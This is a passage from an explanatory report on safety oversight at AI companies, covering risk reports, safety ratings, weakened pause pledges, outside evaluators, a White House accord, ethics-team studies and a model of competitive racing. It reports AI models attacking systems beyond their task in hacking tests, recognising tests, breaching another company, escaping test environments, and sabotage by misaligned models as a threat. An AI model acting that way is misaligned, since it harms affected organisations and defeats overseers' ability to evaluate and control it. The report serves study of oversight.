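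Some of the evidence for that judgement is encouraging. OpenAI gave its models the hardest of the hacking exercises in a simulation that also offered tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough. Models can also recognise tests, as Jacob Coxon told reporters, and a test based on a famous incident may be easier to recognise than most.

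The August decision was also fairly easy for safety staff to win, because OpenAI had committed in writing to pausing at the Critical level and its models had just been in the news for attacking another company. It would be more revealing to know what happens when testers want to hold back a model after an ambiguous result, with no recent scandal and a rival about to launch.

### Anthropic raises its risk estimate

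Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the 14 August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In that edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

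The estimate concerns a model that has real power inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed this kind of sabotage as its first threat. The August edition also revealed an internal model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Anthropic's best released model. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August edition covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July.

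Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had disclosed a good deal it did not have to, some of it alarming, and that this was slightly reassuring, provided the company had not left out the worst. Anthropic's report is decent evidence that its safety staff can reach an unwelcome conclusion and get it published.

It is weaker evidence that the conclusion changed anything. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development in general. A few days later, after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did not announce a delay to its next big training run until November. Because "low" and "very low" come without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk rose slightly or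 tenfold.

### The AI Safety Index

Outside ratings, unlike incidents, make it possible to compare companies. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, the alignment researcher David Krueger, and Robert Trager, who studies how governments can manage AI. Microsoft was not among the nine companies.

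| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall grade** | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| **Score** | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
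| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The score averages the experts' grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, but the drop may mean very little. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02. If one of the seven experts had graded it a third of a letter higher throughout, its score would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep the C+. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, about two letters, is much harder to attribute to chance.

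The experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which agrees with the former employees' accounts and the estimate of two or three safety staff. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group on releases, and the experts advised the company to remove that power. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement.

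These findings bear on authority, the part of oversight that staff counts don't measure. But they are not fully independent of the rest of the record, because the experts relied mostly on public documents and news reports. A well-publicised resignation could lower a company's grade, and the grade could then seem to confirm the complaint behind the resignation. The institute also sent companies a survey, which five of the nine completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI did not reply. A company that answers can get credit for good practices that aren't publicly known.

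The institute grades AI companies, but it has also long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the results by saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Several of the experts share the institute's concern. Their shared concern probably makes the grades harsher, especially for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. It has less effect on the ranking, unless the experts dislike some companies more than others. The French company Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises developers who let customers download and adapt their models.

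The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades describe OpenAI before most of the events that people now argue about, including the breach, the July reorganisations and the August pause. The experts advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely, and later events have supported that advice.

### Weaker pledges to pause

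The panel's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

Anthropic made the clearest change. In February 2026, it withdrew its commitment to stop training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

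Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks. The frameworks therefore now cover more dangers, but the promises to stop have weakened. The panel also complained that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

A pledge to pause gives safety staff an argument they don't otherwise have. Suppose a tester finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold. If the pledge is unconditional, she can point to the company's own rule, and an executive who wants to continue has to break it. If the pledge depends on what rivals do, the executive can reply that another company is about to release a similar model. The discussion then moves to a subject the tester knows little about, and she loses some of her authority even though she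 still has her job and her test results.

Anthropic's argument for conditional pledges is reasonable when a careful company would lose ground to a careless one. But every company can make this argument, because each considers itself more responsible than at least one rival, and no company will pause if each waits for the others to do so first.

Russell said that companies were now planning to release systems even when it was "demonstrably unsafe to do so". Later events suggest that he overstated this. OpenAI paused some training in August without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic has since announced a delay of its own. Both did more than their weakened pledges seemed to require, though only for weeks.

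### Outside evaluators

If internal staff have lost authority, outsiders might make up for some of that loss. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues, which took place before the promise, is the best guide to how such access might work.

OpenAI was generous in some ways. It planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. It shared more than a thousand full records of agents' work. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

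But OpenAI set the questions and the dates, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited how many passages of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could quote. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stood by their conclusions.

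The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since said a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. A reader of the investigation's LessWrong version wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, when it can demand evidence whether or not the airline wants to help. The reader suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents.

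Employee-like access would meet many of METR's requirements, but employees, like outside evaluators, can't normally halt a release. Evaluators can refuse to endorse a model and can publish what their agreement allows, but they can't make OpenAI answer a question, keep a particular contact on staff or renew their access. OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact that autumn. Whatever the reason, the dismissal showed how much the arrangement depends on the company.

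Outside testing also has risks. At both Anthropic and Meta, mistakes in an outside company's test environment let models reach the internet. An evaluator with a small staff may have more trouble than the developer in containing a model that is very good at hacking.

### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than any evaluator because it can halt a release, and it had the authority to block Astra.

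The committee's power over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype responsible. Part-time directors would also have had to learn about the message board from staff who did not realise its importance. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its August and September announcements about Astra, so it is unclear whether the directors made the decisions, approved them or were only briefed on them.

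Unlike OpenAI's testers, the committee can compel executives to wait. But it relies on staff to notice problems, so having fewer or less independent staff would weaken it even if its legal powers stayed the same.

### The White House agreement

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published an accord on AI safety signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It provides for internal controls and monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

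The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed the dates that the companies have since accepted:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is complying.

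Forming a real safety team would be a big change for xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already have people who do this work and could probably meet the requirement by listing some of them. The published commitments don't specify how many people a team needs, whom it should report to or whether it can delay a model. After the dispute over whether Preparedness still exists, OpenAI could call almost any group of safety staff the team.

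Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards to audit. They will write those standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who depends on a company for fees may hesitate to criticise it. This is a familiar problem in financial auditing, though the law punishes some failures there.

Nobody can use the accord to force a company to publish an audit, follow the audit's advice or stop a launch. But it gives the companies' safety staff something to cite when they ask for time or money, and missing a deadline agreed with the White House would embarrass a company. A company could still meet every deadline while its safety staff lost authority.

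In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over records of who saw the warnings in May and why staff let the test continue in June. No outside evaluator has been able to establish either. But attorneys general usually investigate after the damage is done, and they may never publish what the records show.

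## Organisational studies and a model of competition

Most public evidence about oversight at AI companies comes from crises and resignations. Interviews with ethics staff reveal more about ordinary working life and help explain how a team can keep its members but lose its influence. Researchers have mostly interviewed people who work on fairness, privacy and similar problems, rather than people who test frontier models for catastrophic risk. Several studies of risk officers at banks and a mathematical model of a race between AI developers are more relevant to the second group.

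### What ethics staff told interviewers

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people from well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Fifteen held senior posts that included some responsibility for ethics, and the other two were outspoken employees. The study calls them "ethics owners" because companies commonly say that whoever is responsible for a project "owns" it.

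Ethics owners had little power in their role. One research leader explained that a review process had to be useful to product teams, because if it was only an obstacle "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Many ethics owners were unsure where in the company they belonged, since legal, policy, research and product design all had some claim to the subject. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, someone raised the problem that annual staff reviews rewarded people for revenue, launches and clicks. The ethics owners were struggling to get any measure of ethics included in these reviews.

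Metcalf and colleagues trace these difficulties to three beliefs common in the industry: that talented people can solve problems outside their own field, that technology can fix most things, and that the market rewards the best solutions. These beliefs encourage the use of tools like checklists, which fit easily into engineers' work but can make ethics look finished once the list is complete. Companies also learn from one another's public scandals but rarely discuss products they decided not to launch, so successful oversight is hard to see from outside.

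For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers at large companies. The ethics workers usually had friendly colleagues who agreed with their aims, but they seldom had the authority to require changes before a launch, so they had to persuade people one at a time. One worker, given the pseudonym Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers make a better product.

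Launch dates were a constant obstacle to ethics work. Product managers controlled the time and money for tasks such as replacing flawed training data, and they tended to resist anything that would delay a product. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training the model, when good advice was expensive to follow. Consultations at the design stage went better, which supports OpenAI's argument for involving safety staff early.

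Companies also judged work by numbers. James was an intern at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that allowing a harmful practice would lose the company more money than restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. This test favoured allowing the practice, because a company can measure a 1% fall in clicks within days but may have nothing to measure when a restriction prevents harm.

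Frequent reorganisations did damage even when nobody lost a job. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what his team had already tried. Staff without formal authority depend on knowing whom to persuade, and they can lose that knowledge in a reorganisation. OpenAI's repeated reorganisation of its safety staff may therefore have done harm even if every researcher kept doing similar work.

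Raising objections could also be risky. Dave, another participant, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected that he would one day have to blow the whistle on a product without any protection.

Both studies rely on small groups of volunteers, and ethics workers have more reason than most to remember advice that managers ignored. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused to take part, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. The study does include a few managers. A director called Siva said he had never needed his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and reviewed its launches. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew to ask about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a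 team at their company.

### More procedure, still low priority

Ethics work has since become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. The studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs, more routine fairness tests and some staff whose performance targets include good documentation. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development.

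These findings are compatible, because a company can create a position and write a procedure without giving anyone enough time to follow it. In many of the studies, practitioners had to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams, and some could check for bias only superficially. Start-ups had even less time and money for such work because they were trying to survive. Managers paid more attention when the demand came from outside the company. Work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers asked for it, and practitioners often cited regulation to get money or staff.

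The figure of 120 is a count of papers, and a paper could be included if some of its interviewees, who numbered about 27 on average, complained about priorities. Only two of the 161 papers included controlled experiments. The review therefore shows that the complaint is very common, but not what share of companies it applies to or whether reviewers' authority has risen or fallen. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which makes the finding about low priority a little more credible because it reflects poorly on their own industry.

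Better tools may not help if engineers don't want to use them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on 11 team meetings at one technology organisation. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that practitioners' resistance to the process was a more pressing problem. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among staff who keep raising concerns about fairness in organisations that reward speed. Tired reviewers probably object less, so fewer objections are poor evidence that products have become safer.

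### Ethics suppression

Many of the people in these studies had a job and a procedure to follow but little effect on decisions. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for this condition, in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical influence on how a company develops and releases AI. It can occur without anyone rejecting ethics or silencing a critic.

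Ethics washing, by contrast, is mostly about appearances, as when a company sets up an ethics board to impress customers and never shows it a product. Ethics suppression can happen to a sincere review team. Suppose a team needs four weeks to examine a model. While the company releases two models a year, the team can get them changed. But if rivals speed up and the company starts releasing a model every three weeks, the reviews begin to finish after the launches. The team then no longer affects releases, although its members and rules are the same.

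Frimpong proposes five mechanisms:

- **Reduced escalation capacity:** reviewers can give advice but can't force anyone to reconsider a decision.
- **Temporal compression:** faster development leaves less time for tests and discussion.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** leaders put speed and market position first.
- **Organisational fragmentation:** engineering, legal, policy and other departments share responsibility, so it is unclear who must act.
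- **Visibility without authority:** the company talks about ethics in public but gives its ethics staff little say.

The last item is more a description of ethics suppression than a cause of it. The other four could be audited separately and would need different remedies. Giving reviewers more time, for example, would not help if managers can ignore their advice.

Frimpong then compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Google had diluted the authority of its oversight by spreading it across many departments. At OpenAI, the urgency of releasing products left less room for caution and dissent. Meta often responded to problems only after deployment. Microsoft had mature procedures and less visible conflict. Frimpong concludes that competition may weaken oversight even at companies with well-developed rules.

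The four cases can't establish how much competition contributes to controversies or internal disputes, because Frimpong chose only companies that faced strong competition and had a documented controversy or dispute. The study includes no company that competed just as hard without a controversy, or that had a controversy without much competition.

Frimpong acknowledges that the study relies on public documents and one researcher's interpretation, and includes no interviews. Some of the evidence is also thin. A passage about the misuse of Meta's Llama models cites two sources, one of which dates from 2018, about five years before Meta released Llama. The account of Microsoft leaves out the recording in which a manager explained the cuts to the Ethics and Society team, although that recording is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything the account includes.

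The concept is still useful because it directs attention to decisions. An outsider can ask when a reviewer last changed a release, and OpenAI could point to its restrictions on Astra in August 2026. But a team that never blocks anything isn't necessarily weak, since developers may fix problems in advance to pass review. To judge the team's influence, an auditor would need to know what the developers had planned before they considered the review.

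### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an explanation of why competition would weaken oversight even at a company whose leaders sincerely fear a disaster. It uses a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

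A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, and skill matters more when μ is larger. A team gains at most one point by abandoning all precaution, which will rarely decide the race if μ is 10 but nearly always will if μ is 0.1.

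If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position. A Nash equilibrium is then a level of precaution that no team would want to change if all the others had chosen it. It can be found by considering what happens if one team lowers its precaution by a tiny amount, ε.

1. **The gain.** The team's score rises by ε. It now beats its best rival in cases where it would have lost by less than ε, which happen with probability of about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), because the rival has the same chance of success. The difference is se, so the expected gain is about (ε/μ) × se.
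2. **The cost.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n.

At the equilibrium the two are equal. Cancelling ε gives se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne). Precaution can't exceed 1, so the full result is

s = min(1, μ/(n·e))

which is the solution in the paper. It gives these levels of precaution:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
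|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Half the enmity: μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Twice the range of skill: μ = 2, e = 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the chance of a disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Teams take less precaution when they have more rivals, because each team is less likely to win and its carelessness only does harm if it wins. Take two teams with a precaution of 0.5, where μ and e are both 1. If one team cuts its precaution by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But the cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005, so it has no reason to make the cut. With five teams, the gain is still 0.005, but the team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the added risk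 lowers its expected payoff by only 0.002. Every team therefore keeps cutting until precaution reaches 0.2.

Information about the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of a disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, and about 67% if each team knows only its own capability or if both teams know both. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

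In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with their AI models and can see roughly where they stand. If the 2013 model of competition is right, public rankings may have made the race more dangerous.

Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

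### How well the model fits real companies

Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. The useful result is the direction of the effects. In the basic version of the model, more rivals, greater enmity and larger rewards for carelessness all reduce precaution.

In the model, precaution is the chance that the winning system is safe, not the number of safety staff. A company could raise that chance without hiring anyone by delaying a training run. A falling staff count is therefore weak evidence that a company is behaving as the model predicts. A pattern of shorter tests or weaker promises to pause would be better evidence.

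Real companies can also coordinate. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging teams and agreeing to take more care than each team would choose alone. OpenAI's call for shared limits in November 2026 was an attempt at such an agreement. Partial ownership may also reduce enmity. Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so neither would lose everything if the rival it partly owns won.

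Distrust can have the same effect as enmity. Suppose a team doesn't mind who wins but believes that its rival's precaution level is only 0.2. If its own level is 0.8, it expects an 80% chance of a safe outcome if it wins and a 20% chance if its rival does. The team therefore has a reason to become slightly less careful in order to win more often, even though it wants only a safe outcome. The basic model leaves this out because every team ends up with the same precaution level. Anthropic's argument for continuing to develop AI while less careful developers do so has a similar logic.

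The model's biggest error is probably its assumption that taking care always slows development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. A customer won't keep paying for an agent that deletes files, and an accident can slow a company down, as when OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach.

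Customer demand for safety could double the equilibrium level of precaution in the model. If that demand means each unit of precaution lowers a team's score by only half a point, the gain from cutting precaution halves while the downside stays the same, and the equilibrium rises from 0.2 to 0.4 with five teams. But customers mainly reward protection against failures they can see. They have little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of losing control of a future model, so the original version may fit catastrophic risk better than everyday reliability.

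The model treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it can't show whether safety staff should be independent or work within product teams. Studies of other industries are more helpful on that question.

### Independent and embedded safety staff

Banks are a useful comparison because many have appointed chief risk officers, and share prices give outsiders a rough measure of the risks banks take. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some banks where risk staff wanted to be an influential expert voice in important decisions, and others where they wanted risk to be a formal part of how the bank managed performance. An expert voice depends on managers' willingness to listen, as the ethics owners found, whereas formal integration gives even unwilling managers a reason to care about risk.

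*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) examined the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. Ellul and Yerramilli scored each company's risk function partly on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience. Companies with high scores in 2006 had less exposure to risky mortgage securities and a smaller share of bad loans during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

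Cautious banks may prefer both powerful risk officers and safe investments. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by tracking changes within each bank over several years, and the link between the two remained. A change in the law later allowed a more direct test.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks to compare those the law forced to change with those that already complied. It also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds. It found no evidence that either the committee or the officer reduced risk, and one method gave weak evidence that the officer increased it.

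The two studies are consistent if a risk officer's power matters more than whether a bank has one. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the officer's pay, rank and experience, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured mainly whether a bank had a risk committee and a risk officer. The law also required the officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, so an independent reporting line may not be enough. However, the researchers couldn't check whether every bank followed that rule. This is discouraging for the White House accord, under which AI companies must form safety teams but can decide how much power to give them.

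A separate safety team may even make other employees less careful. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) linked the appointment of chief risk officers to banks' growing use of new and risky derivatives. The officers wanted the best return for a given amount of risk, which made derivatives attractive. According to a University of Toronto article, Kim Pernell also thinks that other managers policed themselves less because the appointments signalled that someone else was handling risk. An engineer at an AI company might similarly relax if a safety team will check the model later. This gives some support to Elon Musk's view that safety is everyone's job.

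Embedding has a different weakness, which is that insiders can get used to signs of danger. Metcalf and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. NASA's engineers and managers knew the shuttle well and followed careful procedures for judging risk, but over time they came to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable. The OpenAI staff who let a test continue after an alert in June 2026 may have made a similar mistake. Someone from outside the project might have found the alert more alarming.

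None of the bank studies tested a mixed arrangement, in which safety staff work beside developers but answer to their own senior leaders. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that established safety fields have rules and cultures, inside and outside the organisation, that make safeguards enforceable and normal. The AI industry relies more on voluntary commitments, which commercial incentives often undermine.

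The comparison with banking is also limited because a bank can estimate its losses from long records of loans and prices, while an AI company has no such record for estimating the chance that its next model will escape human control. Bank risk fell after the Dodd-Frank Act, although the new committees and officers don't seem to have made banks safer. The end of the financial crisis may explain some of the fall, but the law also introduced stress tests and restrictions on trading, and these external rules may also have reduced risk.

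## How critics and defenders interpret the evidence

Few people dispute the main events, such as the end of Superalignment or the layoffs at Microsoft. Critics and defenders disagree about why companies that say they are building something dangerous would weaken the teams that study the danger. Some critics think AGI could kill everyone and the companies have become reckless. Others think AGI is largely a sales pitch. Defenders say critics have mistaken reorganisation for neglect, or that oversight teams did little good.

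### A company's own standard

In May 2024, days after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, the law professor Peter Salib accused the company of inconsistency in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024). He argued that readers could accept his criticism without believing that AI threatened humanity, because OpenAI itself had said "over and over" that it did. Sam Altman had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By this reasoning, a company that believes AI is this dangerous should pay for safeguards, whatever others think.

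Salib considered innocent explanations for OpenAI's decision to disband the team. The company might have worked out how to make any AI safe, or realised that it would never build a dangerous one. Either would have made the team obsolete, and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, might have been complaining to stay relevant. Salib found this implausible because both could easily have moved to equally well-paid work on making models more capable. Even if OpenAI's leaders had honestly changed their minds, he thought it "wildly irresponsible" to disband the team ten months after founding it.

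Salib left out OpenAI's explanation that it still took the danger seriously but preferred testing models under development to theorising about future ones. That may be a bad plan, but it is consistent with that concern. He also argued that people who feared AI would leave OpenAI only if it had abandoned safety, since there was hardly a better place to work on the problem. But Leike was at Anthropic within two weeks and Sutskever founded his own company, so both had good alternatives.

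Salib's title is too strong for the OpenAI of 2026. A company that had stopped caring about the danger should have let its safety staff dwindle and ignored bad test results. OpenAI kept closing teams, but it almost certainly employs more safety staff than in early 2023, and it restricted work on Astra within a day of a worrying result. A narrower criticism is better supported. OpenAI once called it important for safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, yet safety staff have probably become a smaller share of the company, and Superalignment never got the computing power that most readers of the pledge would have expected.

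xAI is a clearer case. Elon Musk used to tell people that climate change would not kill everyone but that AI "could render humanity extinct", according to a passage from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). His own AI company had two or three people working full time on safety. The charge doesn't apply to Microsoft's cuts of 2022 and 2023, because Microsoft had not yet adopted the goal.

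It is harder to say how much safety work would be enough. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Taken literally, that implies over 800 million expected deaths, and devoting 5% of Anthropic's staff to safety looks like a feeble response. But the right number of safety staff depends on how much each additional person would lower the risk. If safety research lacks time or good ideas rather than people, a six-week delay might help more than moving 100 employees to safety work. Critics who call the companies inconsistent set no threshold, so a company can nearly always reply that it is doing enough.

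### AGI as a badly chosen goal

Many AI ethics scholars think the mistake came earlier, when companies and researchers chose AGI as their goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and assume they share a goal.
- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts lead to experiments that nobody could fail.
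- **Presuming value-neutrality:** a choice about what society should want passes for a technical one.
- **Goal lottery:** luck or incentives, rather than merit, decide which goal wins.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for.
- **Normalised exclusion:** the people a system affects, and experts in other fields, have no say in its purpose.

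The critics' example of a goal lottery is the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which is based on economically valuable work. This definition suits a company that needs revenue, but economic value is a contentious way to choose what a whole field should build.

The lack of a defined use for a general system affects oversight staff most. Someone testing a hiring tool knows who will use it and can check whether it marks down women, but a system that is supposed to do anything has no such list of uses, so some of the testing has to wait until customers find them. Gebru and Torres made a similar argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), writing that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions and that a universal system has none. They want researchers to work on defined tasks that safety protocols can be written for.

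Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, through a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. They argue that people in these movements use the language of safety to evade accountability. This history might explain why some people find AGI attractive, but it can't show what an AI system will do or why a manager closed a team. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), also sceptics, warned in *Unsocial Intelligence* that critics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are.

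The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is more concerned with money and power. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of a machine that can solve everything takes priority over every existing way of solving problems. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed data centres' effect on the climate by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. AI Now also argues that talk of AGI leads people to treat technical staff as experts on fields they don't know, and to overlook people who know those fields, such as nurses. David Robinson's remark that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of aviation or nuclear safety fits this complaint well.

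Defenders of the goal can answer that AGI only needs a better definition, which Google DeepMind tried to supply with its scale of levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts might work. But they argue that AGI appeals to people as a goal because it promises one unifying vision, and they want computing power spread across many specific goals instead. They also think the word has become too loaded for any definition to fix.

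Safety staff at the leading companies test for particular abilities rather than for AGI, and OpenAI's Critical level for hacking is about as specific as the critics could ask for. A company can therefore have a vague goal and still use precise tests. However, OpenAI's "research intern" target is also vague, since the company announced that it had reached the target but published no pass mark.

The goal of building AGI is at most one of several reasons why ethics teams shrank. If pursuing it diverts resources from work on present harms, ethics teams should shrink while teams working on catastrophic risk grow. Google roughly fits this pattern, since its AGI safety team grew while its ethics staff lost their leaders. But Microsoft and Meta made their cuts before either had announced AGI as a goal, and Anthropic expanded its Societal Impacts group while pursuing AGI.

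Part of AI Now's case is also out of date. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. By October 2026, Ortutay was describing AI systems that solve problems beyond human capacity. But the objection that AGI is badly defined does not depend on AGI being far away, and it becomes more pressing once companies start announcing that they have built it.

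### Fear as a sales pitch

Another reply to Salib is that companies talk about extinction because it sells. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, calls this "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. On this view, a machine that could destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors want to own such machines, so talk of safety advertises the same product as talk of AGI. Timnit Gebru made much the same argument on Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she accused Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing their systems as "all-knowing" instead of discussing how unreliable they are.

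Salib had already answered this in 2024, noting that cigarette and opioid companies hid from customers that their products might kill them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the danger of a cigarette adds nothing to its appeal. The danger and the usefulness of AI both come from what it can do, so a frightening claim about AI is also a boast about its abilities.

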